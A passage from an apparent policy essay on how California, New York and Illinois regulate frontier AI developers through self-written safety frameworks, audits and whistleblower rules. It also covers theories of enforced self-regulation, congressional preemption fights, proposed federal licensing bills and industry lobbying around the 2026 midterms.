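Neither list includes journalists or outside evaluators. If Tomek Korbak is right that OpenAI dismissed him over his communications with METR, this part of SB 53 would not obviously cover him, although older Californian whistleblower law might. The protection is more useful to someone who has found a reportable danger than to someone who wants to debate with colleagues at other labs how to measure one.

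Of the three states, only Illinois requires an audit, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor and the lab may not have a financial interest in each other, and the lab may not make the auditor's payment depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents. The lab must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

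Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls these "safety audits of frontier AI models", which slightly overstates what they cover. The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law's section on frameworks, which includes following its own framework. An auditor who found the framework's limits reckless could recommend better procedures, but the law provides no standard for judging those limits. Still, the audits are a firmer arrangement than the outside evaluations that labs have invited, because a lab cannot cancel them.

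### Why let companies write the rules?

This kind of law has a respectable theory behind it. In *Responsive Regulation*, Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) called their version "enforced self-regulation" and argued that companies often know far more about their own dangers than any inspector can. The American parent company of one Australian drug factory sent three inspectors twice a year, unannounced, for more than a week each time. The government sent one inspector for one day a year, and the factory knew when to expect the visit.

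A company's own rules can also fit its equipment and change as the equipment does. A statute for a whole industry has to suit every company in it, so it tends to become very long or very vague. But companies that are more capable of regulating themselves are, in Ayres and Braithwaite's words, "not necessarily more willing".

They therefore added public controls over the company's rules. A regulator would approve the rules or send them back as too weak, and could not approve anything below minimum standards set by the legislature. Public interest groups would comment on drafts. The company's head of compliance would have to tell the regulator whenever managers overruled a safety recommendation, and failing to do so would be a crime.

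American coal mines already worked partly this way. Operators wrote their own plans for holding up the roof, and federal officials approved them. After the Vanhoose Coal Company ignored its approved plan, a roof fall killed one miner and injured another. A company official went to jail for 60 days.

The state AI laws make a company's own rules binding but leave out the approval, the minimum standard and the public comment. They are closer to another of Ayres and Braithwaite's examples, the American rules on oil spills. A company that stored oil had to write a spill-prevention plan and could be fined for departing from it, but the Environmental Protection Agency reviewed the plan only if oil spilled. An engineer still had to certify beforehand that the plan followed good engineering practice, whereas Illinois's auditor comes in afterwards and certifies less.

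Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, explain when a legislature should require companies to study their own hazards and plan for them. If the companies are much alike and change slowly, the legislature can order them to use a particular technology. If officials can measure results cheaply, it can set a required result, such as a maximum level of pollution. Management-based regulation is for cases where neither condition holds.

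Their main example is meat inspection. Inspectors used to check carcasses by sight and smell, which does not reveal bacteria. From 1996 the US Department of Agriculture required meat plants to identify where contamination could occur in their process, set their own limits for each point and keep records. Frontier AI has the same two difficulties: the technology changes within months, and nobody can measure the chance of a catastrophe by counting past ones.

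Coglianese and Lazer also use a simple model of the company's incentives. Let *C* be the cost of making a proper plan and *M* the company's net gain from carrying it out, which may be negative. The company cannot know *M* until it has made the plan, so it begins with an expected value, *E(M)*.

- If *E(M)* is greater than *C* and *M* turns out positive, the company will plan and follow the plan without any law.
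- If *E(M)* is less than *C* but *M* would be positive, the government only has to make the company plan.
- If *E(M)* is greater than *C* but *M* turns out negative, the company will plan willingly and then has to be made to follow through.
- If *E(M)* is less than *C* and *M* is negative, the government has to enforce both steps.

They think the last case is probably the most common. A company in that position will carry out a costly plan only if it expects the penalty for ignoring the plan to exceed the loss from following it.

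If a lab's framework told it to delay a model for a month, at a cost of $50 million in sales, the lab would be $49 million better off releasing the model anyway, even if a $1 million penalty were guaranteed. The actual gain would be smaller, because a state might count several violations and the lab would also suffer in the press and with investors. But these penalties apply only to labs with annual revenue above $500 million, so California's maximum for one violation is less than 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue. The EU can fine a lab up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover.

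Raising the penalty would not solve everything, because companies punished for breaking their plans have a reason to promise less and to hide what their planning revealed. The regulator then needs enough expertise to recognise a weak plan. Coglianese and Lazer cite a 2002 federal report that found meat inspectors generally lacked the training to judge the new plans. California and Illinois have given much of this work to their emergency agencies, and New York has given it to an office in its Department of Financial Services. New York and Illinois will charge the labs for the cost of this work, so their offices could afford to hire people who understand the frameworks.

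The meat rules also suggest a remedy, since the Department of Agriculture set its own limits for *E. coli* and *Salmonella* rather than relying on the plants' plans alone. A state could likewise let a lab write most of its own framework but prescribe one or two tests and the results that would bar a release.

### The limits that two governors removed

Legislators in both California and New York had voted for stricter rules. California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024, would have forbidden developers to release a very large model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling "critical harm", such as an attack that killed many people. Before training a very large model, a developer would also have needed a way to shut it down completely. The attorney general could have asked a court to stop violations.

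"Unreasonable" is a vague word, and the developer would have been the first to interpret it, but a judge could have overruled the developer's interpretation of its own limits.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be as dangerous, and that it applied strict rules even to models used for nothing risky. He then convened a group of experts, and SB 53 followed their report. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described the new bill as "much narrower" than SB 1047 and "very light-touch". Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. His first objection also applies to SB 53, which has the same threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, but a mistaken threshold does less damage in a law that mainly requires developers to publish information.

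In *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), the Office of the Governor of California presented the law as good for business as well as safety.

New York took a similar course. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 barred large developers from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes, which became law on 27 March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment replaced the original article with a version of California's law, removing the ban on unreasonably risky releases and cutting the maximum penalties by 90%.

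Both governors were elected, so their decisions were part of the democratic process. But they left the companies to set the limits, after two legislatures had voted to set limits in law.

Illinois legislators approved SB 315 without that fight. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records votes of 52 to 5 in the Senate and 110 to none in the House, with sponsors from both parties. The margin shows that regulating frontier labs is popular with politicians of both parties. It may also have been so wide because a law that requires companies to keep their own promises is easier to agree on.

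### Uses that legislators did decide

American legislatures have been firmer about particular uses of AI. The federal Take It Down Act, which Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. Websites must remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request. Congress set these rules itself instead of asking companies to write frameworks describing their own approach. The House of Representatives passed the bill by 409 votes to 2.

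In August 2025 Illinois banned AI from providing psychotherapy. Licensed therapists may use it for administrative work, but they have to make the therapeutic decisions. Here a legislature has fully rejected one use of AI, although the ban will be harder to enforce when someone talks to a general chatbot about their troubles.

California's 2025 law on companion chatbots, which are designed to keep people company, mixes the two methods. The legislature itself decided that operators must remind users they know to be children, at least every three hours, to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. It left operators to write their own protocols for conversations about suicide, but required these to include referrals to crisis services. People harmed by a violation can sue, whereas under the three frontier laws only the attorney general can sue for the main penalties. The New York and Illinois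 laws expressly rule out private lawsuits.

The difference comes from the difficulty of writing the law, not from indifference to catastrophe. Legislators can describe a fake nude image or a therapy session and ban anyone from producing or offering it. They have more trouble describing the ability that makes a model too dangerous to release, and the people who could help them mostly work for the labs or depend on the labs for access. Yet SB 1047 shows that they could have set a general standard and left courts to apply it, as they do when they require drivers to take reasonable care.

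### Congress tries to override the states

For most of 2025, Congress's main question about AI was whether to stop the states from regulating it. In May the House passed Trump's tax and spending bill by a single vote. The bill included a clause that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Supporters argued that a company could not sensibly follow fifty sets of rules, and that the resulting delay would help China. On 1 July the Senate removed the clause by 99 votes to 1. Republican leaders tried again in the autumn, through the annual defence bill, and failed.

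Trump then signed an executive order in December 2025 directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In the same order, he threatened some states with the loss of federal broadband money. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the White House still needed Congress to act. In March 2026, the White House published recommendations for a federal statute that would override state regulation of AI development.

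The complaint about fifty sets of rules is weak for frontier models, though it has some force in general. California, New York and Illinois copied each other so closely that a lab can write one framework for all three. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* presents New York's changes as a move towards California's law. California and New York let a lab meet their incident-reporting duties by following an equivalent federal rule, if state officials have approved it. Illinois would accept a federal substitute for its whole law, but only if the substitute also required independent audits.

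A fairer objection is that three states have in effect legislated for the whole country. A lab is unlikely to keep separate frameworks for Illinois and Texas, and Texans don't elect the Illinois General Assembly. Congress could answer this objection by passing a national standard. The clause that failed in 2025 would have removed the states' rules without replacing them with federal ones, leaving the decisions to the labs.

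### Bills that would let the government refuse

The proposals in Congress had changed a great deal by December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet*, an article published that month in the newsletter *Transformer*, compares three of them, none of which has passed. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, without overriding stronger state laws.

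| Proposal | Main sponsors | What the government could refuse or limit |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Lori Trahan | Could block a dangerous model, but sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Adam Schiff | An advanced model would need approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Has one Republican backer | Could block a dangerous model and limit how fast capabilities grow |
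| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar | Would ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development |

A lab can now release a model unless somebody finds a legal way to stop it. Schiff's MONITOR Act would require the lab to get approval first, as Britain does with fertility clinics and Europe does with genetically modified crops. But a rule about releases does not by itself cover models that a lab keeps for its own researchers, and automated AI research would begin with those models.

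The SAFE AI Act goes further in that direction. It would put government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties. Its limits on the growth of capabilities would affect whether labs can train more powerful models, the decision they now guard most closely. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, a long time in an industry that replaces its models several times a year.

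Trahan's bill is harder to classify because it would give the regulator real power to block dangerous models but set no binding standards. The regulator would have to decide case by case what counts as dangerous, which would give officials more discretion and labs less warning of what might get a model blocked. The Commerce Department already used export law in June to force Anthropic to withdraw two models, so all three bills would partly replace an improvised power with one that Congress had debated and defined. They would still place that power in a department whose head answers to the president.

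In September 2026, Sanders and Casar introduced their bill to ban superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits. It would also create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. *Reason*, a libertarian magazine, argued in November that the wording would make today's AI illegal. If so, the bill would take away products that millions of people use, and its sponsors would have to narrow the definition before it had any chance of passing. Casar has since called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress. *Newsweek* reported that Sanders again urged a pause and a ban in a Senate speech in early December.

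These proposals will lapse if the present Congress does not pass them before it ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors would then have to introduce them again.

### The money and the midterms

Their chances improved in November 2026, when Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, reports that candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, children's use of chatbots and electricity bills that voters blamed on data centres. The firm expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas.

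The industry had tried to prevent this. Leading the Future, a campaign group that favours light federal rules over state laws, raised about $125 million in 2025. Its main backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In November 2025, a month before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, the group named its first target, Alex Bores, the state legislator who had sponsored the act and was running for Congress. Meta set aside $65 million for state elections. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want AI safeguards. These early sums understate what the groups had by November 2026, but the industry's side started with far more money.

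*What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, published in *Transformer* after the election, judged that the industry's groups had done poorly and the pro-safety groups well, but that AI had decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Both can be true, because in a year when one party wins widely, a group can do well by having backed that party's candidates. The result is therefore weak evidence that voters punished the labs, though it is better evidence that $125 million did not buy the industry a friendly Congress.

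A Democratic majority cannot make these bills law without Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each house to override his veto. His administration has shown it is willing to stop a release through its own voluntary framework and export powers, but it may not want Congress to decide when it can do so.

### Why lobby a parliament you can ignore?

The $100 million spent on elections suggests that the AI industry's leaders think legislatures can still stop them, or at least make it expensive to continue. That is hard to reconcile with Beck's account, in which companies have little need to argue with legislators because they invest in private and parliament discovers the results too late to refuse them.

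Lobbying is also a different kind of influence from the one that interested Beck most. The doctors who offered IVF in 1982 acted without a vote in the Bundestag, whereas the backers of Leading the Future want a particular vote from Congress. The ten-year clause would have combined the two routes by using an act of Congress to keep state legislatures from interfering with the labs. If it had passed, the labs' freedom to set their own limits would have had the authority of Congress behind it, and Beck could no longer have said that nobody had voted on it.

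The labs also want different things. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and paid for a campaign against candidates whom OpenAI's president was helping to fund. A company that already tests its models carefully may welcome a law that makes its rivals pay for testing too, whereas Beck treats business as a fairly united force that prefers to be left alone. Disagreement among companies can produce better law than the industry as a whole would choose, but it can also produce law that fits one company's habits. The second possibility matters for SB 53, whose framework resembles what the leading labs were already publishing.

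Campaigners helped to write the law as well. The California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), an official analysis of SB 53, lists three advocacy groups, Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project, as the bill's source. Beck expected civic subpolitics to work mainly through courts, the press and protest, but these groups worked through a legislature. They got whistleblower protection and incident reports, though not the limits in SB 1047.

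Ayres and Braithwaite also trusted such groups. They wanted the law to give public interest organisations a formal place beside the regulator and the company, so that the company could not quietly win the regulator over. *Self‐interest and responsive regulation* argues that they underestimate the "subtle and multifarious influences of interest groups". That criticism looks strong after Newsom's veto of SB 1047 and Hochul's negotiations over the RAISE Act. Both came after the public votes, when a company with a large tax bill and many local employees has an obvious advantage. The three state laws give campaigners no formal role. Campaigners can read a lab's framework and report an incident, but they cannot make anyone reconsider a threshold they think is too high.
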